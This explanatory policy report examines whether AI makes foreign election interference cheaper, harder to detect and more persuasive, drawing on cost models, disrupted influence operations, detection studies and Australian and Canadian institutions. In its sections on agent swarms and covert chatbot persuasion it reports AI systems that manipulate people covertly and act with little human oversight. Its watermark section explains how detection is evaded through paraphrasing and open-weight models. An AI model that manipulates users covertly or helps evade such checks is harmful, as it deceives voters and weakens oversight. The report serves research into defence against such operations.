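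In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) built an early model of this kind for short social media posts. In the model, AI saves money when the number of times faster it is to review a post than to write one exceeds the number of drafts needed to get a usable one. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the operators roughly break even when one draft in five is usable. Musser did not know the true gain in speed, so he ran the calculation 10,000 times with values between two and ten. On average, AI became worthwhile once about 25 per cent of drafts were usable. At 75 per cent, the cost of a post fell by about two-thirds, which would save more than US$3 million over ten million posts.

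The one-minute review in the example makes the reviewer ten times as fast as the writer. This is the top of Musser's range, so the example gives an optimistic estimate of the savings from AI. With a five-minute review, at the bottom of that range, the whole campaign is only 1.3 times cheaper. Cutting back on review can also make the propaganda less persuasive. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that propaganda from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the instructions, selected the best output or did both. Today's models probably need less help than GPT-3 did.

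The A$5 post also costs much more than the ones Musser studied. Press reports on Russian operations gave wages of roughly US$1.40 to US$9.50 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, or an average of US$0.44 a post. At that price, 10,000 human-written posts would cost US$4,400. AI would save about US$3,000 of that, which is very little for a government. The Russian network Rybar put the annual budget of its most ambitious African project at up to US$600,000, in plans that OpenAI saw because a user asked ChatGPT to translate and edit them. Rybar's proposals included local agents and large events.

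AI saves a state little money on crude posts by badly paid staff, unless the state wants millions of them. It saves more when it replaces scarce skills, such as the fluent English behind the Alice Johnson articles. Musser's results depended mostly on wages rather than on what AI companies charged, so cheaper models since 2023 change these savings less than a model whose drafts need no checking would.

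Musser left out the cost of accounts, assuming that an existing propaganda outfit had already paid it, but noted that it may be much larger than the cost of writing. Treating it as fixed is a simplification, because operators who post more need more accounts and have to replace the ones that platforms catch.

AI companies can make influence campaigns more expensive by banning users, but only while those users have no good substitute. In Musser's model, if an open-weight model works 90 per cent as well as a monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than US$250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the operators switch to the open-weight model. The Chinese user's reports to superiors described experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, which suggests that officials had already switched.

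### A Russian website before and after AI

Musser had to estimate what AI would do for a propagandist, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what it did for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The researchers copied its archive before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles it had published from April to November that year.

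The operators switched to AI on or about 20 September. Until then, they had copied every article from other sites. After that, the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures matched articles published elsewhere. One of the first new articles still carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline, which gives a smaller increase. Articles also ranged more widely across subjects, with the average score on a 28-topic measure of breadth rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns and crime came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The extra volume did not make the site less credible to the 880 Americans they surveyed.

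This is good evidence that AI raised output, but it does not measure the saving in the cost model, because DC Weekly had few writers to replace. Its operators had been copying articles word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and changing the occasional name, which was already very cheap. AI let them take a story from a mainstream source and add the slant they wanted, or translate one from Russian. They also used it to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to run.

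Wack and colleagues had no figures for what the site spent, and they acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They studied one website and had no similar site without AI to compare it with. The Hamas attack on Israel came less than three weeks after the switch and would have given any news site more to publish, though the 2.4-fold rise is probably too large for the attack alone to explain.

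DC Weekly's AI articles were mainly there to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, would seem credible. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. AI made it cheaper to produce the other articles that helped such a story pass as news. That may matter most when an operation gets caught and needs new sites. Soon after the BBC's report, the same operation was running new sites under the names of other American cities.

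### Why more posts seldom bring more readers

The companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for operations that stay within a single community, to category six, for those that provoke a policy change, violence or some other concrete action. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in 2024, rose above category two.

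Some much larger operations have done no better since. The French agency backed its 70 websites with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters, but Anthropic saw little engagement from real people and put the network in category two. A Chinese unit reported making over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. At the example's price of A$0.67 a post, the writing alone would cost more than A$220 for each post that passed that mark. When OpenAI looked for the videos attacking Takaichi on one YouTube channel, the most popular had four views.

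A batch of posts from the Rybar network comes close to an experiment on how much an account's following affects a post's reach. Someone asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. The tweets were worded differently and six is a small sample, but the gap is so large that follower counts explain it much better than the wording does.

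A TikTok account with few followers can still reach many people, because TikTok shows users videos from accounts they do not follow. According to OpenAI (2025), a Russian-linked channel with an AI newsreader had about 1,900 followers, yet one of its 56 videos got 63,300 views. Another got only 87, so an operation cannot count on this reach. OpenAI found no evidence that the channel's videos had any wider effect.

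Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that operators can generate the content but still need a credible way to put it in front of people. Distribution remains the bottleneck because AI has not increased the amount of attention people have to give. When every operation can produce ten times as much, each post competes with more posts, including those of other propagandists. Accounts also take months or years to gain followers and can lose them all in a single ban.

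Most of the operations that found an audience did so through outlets that already had one. The propaganda in the Central African Republic aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created in 2017, and reached category four. Staff of Russian state media used Claude to help with sub-editing and published through Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which already had audiences. Another Russian operation invented a scholar named Manuel Godsin, and OpenAI found 53 online articles under his byline. The operation's Facebook pages attracted few followers, but African news websites published the articles. The Iranians behind Alice Johnson used the same method with outlets that covered Australia.

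Here AI does help a little with distribution. A well-written article and a polite covering letter can get an operation's material into somebody else's publication, and AI makes both cheap to produce. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that the company credited AI with helping operators reach wider audiences and improve their scale, efficiency, fluency and editing.

The highest-rated case relied heavily on people. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Latin America in category five, the first it had disrupted at that level, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the most complex so far. The Russians ran a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented woman, "Mia Clark", and hired staff in the region who did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published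 was original research by those employees, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they evidently thought it was also worth paying for researchers with real contacts, who cost far more than 10,000 tweets.

### New sellers, and GoLaxy

Lower costs may matter more to people who could not have run an operation before than to big states. One person ran the Bangladeshi network with 29 Claude accounts. The French agency and the Turkish technology company sold influence to clients, and the agency's websites supported whichever political side suited the client. Anthropic points out that a client who hires such a firm can deny involvement and does not need to build anything. A foreign government with no propaganda staff could buy a campaign this way, although Anthropic found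 no evidence that a government had directed the French network.

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, is at the more ambitious end of this market. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States obtained some of the company's internal papers, which the university has released as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security). Defense One (2025) reports that the papers indicate the company has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

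The papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that, according to a discussion on Lawfare, collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates personas to match. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The researchers also say GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan.

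In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), two of the Vanderbilt researchers contrast this with earlier election interference, which relied on generic bots and mass targeting and probably had limited impact. They argue that the greater danger now is propaganda that enters everyday conversation unnoticed. The papers are strong evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. A profile of a politician doesn't show that a message reached them, and companies tend to present their products favourably in slides. If the system works as described, it would mainly reduce the cost of choosing targets and tailoring messages, which are too laborious for people to do for thousands of individuals.

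### Groups of AI agents

Some researchers expect AI to take over running accounts as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. They also need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could then run thousands of personas that settle into online communities and gradually shift the discussion.

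Many operations that use AI do not meet that definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from campaigns in which people use AI to manage several accounts. The top level of its four-level scale covers agents that change their own intermediate goals and divide tasks among themselves. Researchers can already study such systems in simulation, as *IO Factory* (2026) does for AI-enabled campaigns, but simulated users cannot show how real ones would respond.

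The published cases fall short of a swarm. The Bangladeshi program ran with little supervision, but it produced fixed batches and the operator scheduled uploads a month ahead, which left no room to adapt to an audience. People in different places shared the exiled Iranian group's agent, but they still decided what to do with it. Hackers have gone further, and the same Anthropic report describes groups of agents that broke into several organisations in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. Agents can therefore already work in groups, and propagandists may soon use them this way. Such groups are better suited to hacking in one respect, because an agent can tell at once whether a password worked but may need weeks to learn whether a community trusts a persona.

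In the cost example, using agents that needed no reviewer would cut the campaign's cost from A$26,700 to about A$20,000. If agents could also maintain the accounts and build their followings, and this halved the fixed costs, the campaign would cost about A$10,000, a seventh of what it cost with human writers.

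## Is interference made with AI harder to recognise?

AI-generated content has become very hard to spot by eye or ear. AI also removes some of the clues that link accounts in a coordinated group. It does least to hide the foreign government behind a campaign, because investigators identify sponsors mainly through servers, payments and informants. Wong's description of interference as "harder to recognise" is therefore truer for voters, who see only the content, than for agencies and companies that can investigate where it came from.

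### Telling by eye and ear

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, with a total of 2,285 participants, the researchers were not confident that people did better than guessing. In six, with a total of 916 participants, the researchers reported that people did better. Text was the hardest to judge, and only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance.

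This tally probably makes people look a little worse than they are. Seven of the experiments had fewer than ten judges, so even a good score could have been luck. Much of the text was specialised, such as radiology reports and medical school applications. Fake restaurant reviews are closer to propaganda, and 151 consumers judged those correctly 53 per cent of the time. For short narratives in Hungarian, 576 readers were right 66 per cent of the time.

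People are much better at recognising a machine when they expect one. In a small study of 21 women, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those who did not. People scrolling through a news feed are usually not expecting a machine.

People do even worse with faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people one face at a time and asked whether it was real. Two groups of about 60 ordinary adults caught only 30 and 31 per cent of the AI faces, when guessing would have caught half. Another 63 participants, chosen for their exceptional memory for faces, caught 41 per cent. Five minutes of training in flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth improved scores among both ordinary adults and those with exceptional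 memory, but newer image generators make fewer of these mistakes. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar problem with ChatGPT images of celebrities. The researchers suspect that the most famous faces are the easiest to fake because the model was trained on more photographs of them. If so, a prime minister may be easier to fake than a new senator.

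In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as US$5 a month. When 304 listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker saying different things, they thought both were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers made the same judgement about 36 silent video clips. They had most trouble with videos that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description.

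| Material | Judges | AI items they called AI | Real items they called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic text in German (from Ramos) | 63 lecturers | 57% | 36% |
| Voices (Barrington and colleagues) | 300 listeners | 61% | 33% |
| Video made from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 87 viewers | 43% | 36% |

The gap between the last two columns is the best measure of skill, since a judge who called everything AI would catch every fake without being able to tell real from fake. The listeners could hear some difference, but the viewers could see almost none. The viewers' result rests on only six AI clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. Viewers caught 79 per cent of clips that a different program had animated from a still picture.

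People have more clues to judge by when they know the speaker. Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people distinguished fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80 per cent of the time. But all these experiments used generators that are now more than a year old, so people probably do worse against current ones and may not realise it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which concerns synthetic evidence in court, describes research that found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could spot AI images and how well they did.

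### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

The evidence suggests that software also struggles to recognise AI-generated content. The experiment with German academic text also tested automated detectors, which were only slightly better than chance. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, published in April 2026, describes current tools as too inaccurate to separate real content from fake.

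Even a much better detector runs into trouble when fakes are rare:

*share of alarms that are right = fakes caught ÷ (fakes caught + genuine posts flagged)*

Suppose 1 per cent of posts are fake, and a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be correct.

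Cutting the detector's false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make 91 per cent of its alarms correct, but a stricter setting usually misses more fakes. The detector can instead be used where fakes are common. If 30 per cent of the posts from a group of already suspicious accounts are fake, 89 per cent of its alarms will be correct even with the 5 per cent false alarm rate. Detectors are therefore much more useful for examining a suspected network than for searching a whole platform.

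An AI text detector may correctly identify the use of AI without helping to identify interference. An accurate detector will flag a migrant in Melbourne who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her English, but not a propagandist who writes every word himself.

### Watermarks and content credentials

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. In images, the pattern consists of tiny changes to the pixels. Google's tools add a watermark, which is how AAP FactCheck identified the picture of Peta Credlin and Murray Watt as AI-made.

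Watermarks in AI-written text are far weaker in short social media posts than in long articles. One design uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, and nudges the model towards one half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words, which make up about half of ordinary writing. The chance of an ordinary 200-word article containing 140 or more of them is less than one in ten million. In a 20-word post, the same proportion is only 14 words, and ordinary writing would reach that about one time in 17.

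People can avoid a text watermark by using an open-weight model with the watermark switched off, or by asking a second model to paraphrase or translate the text. Heavy editing can damage the watermark in a picture. Someone could also use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, then point to the watermark this adds as proof that the photograph is fake.

Content credentials record where a file came from. A camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file, then uses a private cryptographic key to sign both the fingerprint and a note of what the device or program did. Anyone can later recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the signed one. They won't match if somebody has altered the file since.

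Credentials are easily lost, because a screenshot does not carry them and platforms may drop them when they compress an upload. A missing credential proves little, since most genuine pictures never had one. A valid credential does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged one. Credentials are most useful to those who want to prove that their own material is genuine, such as news agencies and electoral commissions.

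### When real evidence passes for fake

Proving that something is genuine matters more as fakes improve. When people caught by real evidence can plausibly call it fake, they gain an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Sarfraz and colleagues cite research on political deepfakes in which awareness of manipulation made people too sceptical of real content.

Participants in the experiments also mistook real material for AI. Viewers wrongly called real nature footage AI in more than half of their judgements, and listeners in the voice experiment rejected about a third of the real recordings. The experimenters had asked these people to look for AI, so the error rates are probably lower in daily life. But someone who denies a real recording only has to make some people doubt it.

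If a foreign official threatens a student in Sydney over the phone and she records it, the official's embassy can claim the voice is an AI clone. Listeners cannot settle the matter by ear, so she needs the original file, the phone company's record of the call or a witness. The embassy can make this claim without using any AI, and public warnings about deepfakes, including those from ministers, may make it more believable.

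### Linking accounts to each other

Investigators used to find networks of false accounts partly because operators pasted the same sentences into dozens of accounts and took profile photos from real people, which a reverse image search could trace. AI can write a different version of the message for each account and invent a new face for each profile. Readers are unlikely to notice. In one of the experiments Ramos reviewed, 565 Americans tried to tell automated social media accounts from human ones and did about as well as if they had guessed.

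But accounts also leave traces in how they behave. Their operators may create them in the same week, run them from the same devices, link to the same websites and stop posting when it is night in another country. Platforms can see nearly all of this, while outside researchers see only the public part, such as the near-simultaneous articles on the French advertising agency's websites.

A single coincidence like that proves little, since unrelated news sites also publish at around the same time after a big event. Investigators look for sites that do so repeatedly. They can also use software that compares the meaning of posts, which finds messages that share an argument but hardly any words. This also flags honest people who agree, so it works best alongside evidence about devices or timing.

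Operators could also use AI agents to vary when the accounts post. That would make the network harder to find, but less effective at making a topic look popular, which requires the accounts to post about it at around the same time.

### Finding the sponsor

Investigators can know that accounts are coordinated without knowing who is paying for them. During the 2022 French presidential election, Viginum, the government agency that later exposed the Pravda network, found 60 cases of inauthentic activity online. According to IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, only five met the definition of foreign interference. One of these was a campaign suggesting that the government was using Dominion voting machines to help Emmanuel Macron. Right-wing accounts in France had picked up the claim, so much of what French voters saw came from French people by the time Viginum raised the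 alarm and the interior ministry publicly refuted it.

Investigators usually trace interference to a country first, then to an organisation and, if possible, to whoever gave the orders. Language mistakes used to help them identify the country, because a Russian speaker's mistakes in English differ from a Persian speaker's. A language model removes these mistakes. It can also add them on request, so an operator could make a post look Russian in order to blame Russia. Investigators should now give less weight to both the presence and the absence of such mistakes.

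AI does little to hide the other evidence. Someone still has to rent servers, register web addresses and pay staff, any of whom might talk to an intelligence service. This evidence has never been easy to get. It usually requires a warrant, a cooperative company or a spy, so the public often has to take an attribution on trust.

Operators who use a commercial chatbot also create new evidence, because the company that runs it can see their instructions. The Alice Johnson articles looked to editors like the work of a fluent freelancer, but OpenAI could see that the people behind them were typing in Persian. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user even gave ChatGPT progress reports written for superiors. Before AI, such material would have stayed on an office computer in another country. However, this evidence often identifies only a country, and the company can no longer collect it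 once the operators switch to an open-weight model.

Attribution is even harder when governments hire criminals or contractors. The Australian Federal Police has warned that investigators in Europe and in Five Eyes countries, including Australia, are increasingly linking organised crime suspects to foreign states or their proxies. In the October 2026 submission reported by Information Age, Ian McCartney of the AFP said he expected AI to further blur the line between organised crime and foreign states. A page owner in Hanoi, a romance scammer and an intelligence officer can all use the same chatbot to write for Australians. Police may have to decide whether a case is fraud or interference before they know who sponsored it.

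In the submission, McCartney listed the reliability of evidence, privacy and resources among the difficulties that police use of AI would bring, but also argued that AI could improve threat detection and allow analysis on a much larger scale. Mike Burgess said in 2024 that ASIO, the security service, had been using AI "for many years", according to The Canberra Times' *Australian spies have used AI for many years*. Neither statement shows how much faster Australian agencies now identify a sponsor.

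### Who does this work in Australia

Identifying who is behind foreign interference often depends on secret intelligence that ASIO collects, including from informants and, with a warrant, by intercepting communications. ASIO can disrupt an operation by warning the target, but it cannot arrest anyone. The AFP can arrest and charge people, but it needs evidence that prosecutors can use in open court, and they often cannot use an informant's report.

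The two agencies jointly lead the Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce, which runs Australia's operational response. The taskforce's job is to "identify, assess, investigate, disrupt and, where possible, prosecute", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* (2024). The Australian Federal Police lists the other members as AUSTRAC, which tracks suspicious payments, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation and the Office of National Intelligence. Together they are well suited to tracing money and computer networks, which AI does not disguise. But none of the six agencies exists mainly to monitor public social media for foreign campaigns, as Viginum does in France.

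The National Counter Foreign Interference Coordinator works in Home Affairs and, with the help of a coordination centre, brings agencies together on policy and public outreach. The coordinator does not run the taskforce's investigations. The official who took the post in July 2025 was also the national counter-terrorism coordinator, and so had to divide their attention between interference and terrorism.

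These bodies have not always meant the same thing by foreign interference. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *Electoral communications escalation scenarios* (2021) noted that the legal definition differed from the policy one, and that the coordination centre and the operational agencies took different approaches. Policy staff could be concerned about a suspicious set of accounts well before police had anything to investigate.

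The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (EIAT) brings together eight agencies, including ASIO and the AFP, to advise the electoral commissioner. It has no investigative powers of its own, and each agency acts under the laws that already apply to it. The taskforce covers federal elections, by-elections and referendums, and helps the states only when they ask.

Under the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *Terms of Reference* (2025), a foreign actor's attempt to affect an election counts as interference if it is deceptive, clandestine or coercive, but an Australian's attempt counts only if it is illegal. A fake local news site that misleads voters without breaking any law would therefore be interference if a foreign actor ran it, but not if an Australian did. The taskforce may be unable to classify the site until someone has worked out who runs it.

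The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) chairs the taskforce and runs the vote. It publicly corrects false claims about how voting works, and before the 2025 election it launched a disinformation register and material on deepfakes, according to The Nightly's *AEC closely monitoring whether to roll out potential security measures*. It does not judge whether political claims are true. A co-chair of the taskforce said it has no legal power to do so in AICD's *Confidence vote*, an article for company directors published before the 2022 election. The AEC can correct a deepfake in which a politician gives the wrong polling date, but not one in which the politician announces an invented tax.

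### Who decides to warn the public

During a federal election, the board of the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (EIAT) decides whether to issue a joint warning. A deputy electoral commissioner chairs the board, which consists of senior officials from the member agencies and other departments. Under the *EIAT Communication Protocol* (2025), the board considers how serious an incident is, whether it could affect the result, how confident officials are about who is responsible, police investigations and foreign policy. No single factor is decisive, and the board can refer a hard case to the heads of the agencies. Ministers and individual agencies can still make their own statements.

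The protocol acknowledges that either issuing a warning during voting or staying silent could look like official interference in the campaign. The board has little guidance on which to choose, because the protocol sets no deadline and no minimum level of certainty.

The taskforce has also used public statements to ease concern about alleged interference. In May 2025, after media reports alleged foreign interference in campaign activity linked to a community association, the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce* (2025) page stated that the taskforce had "no information to indicate" such interference. This statement is weaker than a finding that no foreign government was involved. The taskforce had reason to be cautious about such allegations. Its pre-election overview, quoted in The Nightly's *Australia's Election Integrity Assurance Taskforce misinformation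 warning ahead of Federal election*, noted that most disinformation does not involve a foreign power.

Although the protocol applies all year, it covers only threats to federal electoral events. For other threats, ministers and agencies decide case by case. Anthony Albanese announced that Iran had directed the arson attacks, and Burgess disclosed the influencers linked to Russian intelligence. An American company revealed the operation behind the Alice Johnson articles, and the ABC found the Australian part of it.

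### Canada's weekly briefings

Canada had a similar system but used it more openly at its federal election in April 2025. A panel of five senior public servants could make a formal announcement if an incident threatened a free and fair election. Smaller operations would have fallen below that threshold and stayed secret. So officials began to disclose some of them through ordinary channels, starting with an operation on the Chinese messaging app WeChat during the Liberal Party's leadership race, according to the Government of Canada's *Threats to the Liberal Party of Canada 2025 leadership campaign* (2025).

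The Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes what the panel chose to reveal at officials' five weekly briefings for journalists during the campaign. On 7 April, officials attributed WeChat posts about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, to China. They published the details in English, French, and simplified and traditional Chinese so that the people most likely to have seen the posts could read the warning. They also mentioned websites that were recycling Russian state media, but did not name the network or blame a country, because few people had engaged with it and publicity might have helped it.

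The panel found the case of Joe Tay harder. Chinese authorities had offered a reward for the Conservative candidate's arrest, and an online campaign against him continued into the election. On 31 March, officials spoke only about intimidation in general, partly to protect his privacy and partly because the posts were drawing little engagement. They named him on 21 April, a week before polling day, after further incidents. The caution was reasonable, but voters in his district waited three weeks for information the panel had from the start of the campaign.

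Canada has since replaced the protocol. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)* adds a place on the panel for someone from outside government, whom ministers are to choose after consulting the parties, and requires a public report after each election. The panel had tried to add an outsider before the 2025 vote but could not get every party leader to agree. CIGI's *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, objects that the basic idea has not changed. The new panel meets between elections to follow threats and raise awareness of them, but it leads the response to incidents only between the dissolution of parliament and the formation of a government. At other times, Canada, like Australia, leaves that response to other officials.

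The weekly briefings are most worth copying. AI makes it easier to run many small operations, each too minor to justify a special announcement, but officials can mention them in a regular briefing. Regular briefings also make any one warning look less like an intervention in the campaign, which is the risk that worries the Australian board. The evidence is limited to one election and the Canadian government's own account of it. But Australia could try them without a new law, since the EIAT's protocol already lets its member agencies make public announcements within their own powers.

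## Does cheaper interference change what voters think?

Several large experiments have found that AI can change people's minds when they agree to discuss politics with it. It is much less clear whether a foreign government could draw enough Australians into such discussions to matter, and Wong did not address that question in her warning.

### What happens when people talk politics with AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side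 than a control group that had no such conversation. A month after one set of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so a propagandist seems to gain more from making many claims than from lying.

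The team also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and using a customised GPT-4o to pick the most promising one to send. An operator hiding from OpenAI would have to build a substitute for that customised model.

In a Nature paper published in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale,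 and the shifts in Canada and Poland reached ten points.

Rand told the news agency AFP that about one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention (AFP, *Studies*, 2025). A third of the American effect remained after a month. Rand added that intentions "aren't the same as actual votes".

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the British researchers Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect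 was no longer detectable. A foreign operator would therefore gain more by starting a conversation in the last week of a campaign than in the previous year.

Getting people to act is a different task from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to discuss a real petition with AI. In the second of two experiments, this made them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions shifted mostly among those who did not. An operator who wants a larger or angrier protest might only need to rouse sympathisers, although marching takes more commitment than signing a petition.

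### Paid participants and passing readers

Participants in these experiments were paid to spend several minutes on a political argument, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone scrolling through a feed has not agreed to consider an argument, may look at a post for only two seconds and will probably see an unrelated one next.

The attention that participants are paid to give may matter more than conversation does. In the 2025 British experiments, some participants only read a 200-word message written by AI. The message still had an effect of about 7 points, though conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. These participants had a reason to read to the end, unlike most people who come across a political post.

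The effect on an electorate depends on two things:

*average change = share of voters who take in the message × change among those voters*

If a conversation moves people by ten points but only one voter in 100 has one, the average change across the electorate is 0.1 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and they continued this for eight weeks. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for those eight weeks, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about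 the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for a single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which was too small to tell apart from zero.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant ones, but four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did raise it, the mention was usually short. Some people also noticed the bias, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were less willing to keep using it.

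Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while a covert mention might have been weeks old. The covert effect was about three times as large among people whose conversations had included an opening for a covert mention in the previous day, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

This experiment imitates a company that secretly alters its own chatbot, which few foreign governments could do. A fake account that starts a conversation is closer to the openly persuasive chat, but its operator has to find a stranger who wants to talk. Velez and colleagues did not test the Pravda network's method of filling the web with claims that chatbots may repeat, and they think biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they found.

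### The case for doubt

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They conclude that the large effects others had predicted did not happen in the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, gives several reasons. Political views are hard to shift, people are generally sceptical of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. People also find reasons to dismiss information they disagree with, and Simon expects them to treat AI the same way.

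Simon also thinks that AI gives only a limited advantage in creating misinformation. There was plenty of it before AI, and many of the people who sought it out already held the views it supported. *The Impacts of Generative AI on Australian Politics*, a 2024 note by Macquarie University students Alkonaisy, Kalinta and colleagues, cites research by Gregory Eady and colleagues on Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election. They found that the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump, and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. If AI made such posts ten times cheaper, the most likely result would be more posts for much the same readers.

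Open campaigning by domestic parties seldom changes many minds either. Velez and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections, and a set of 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them.

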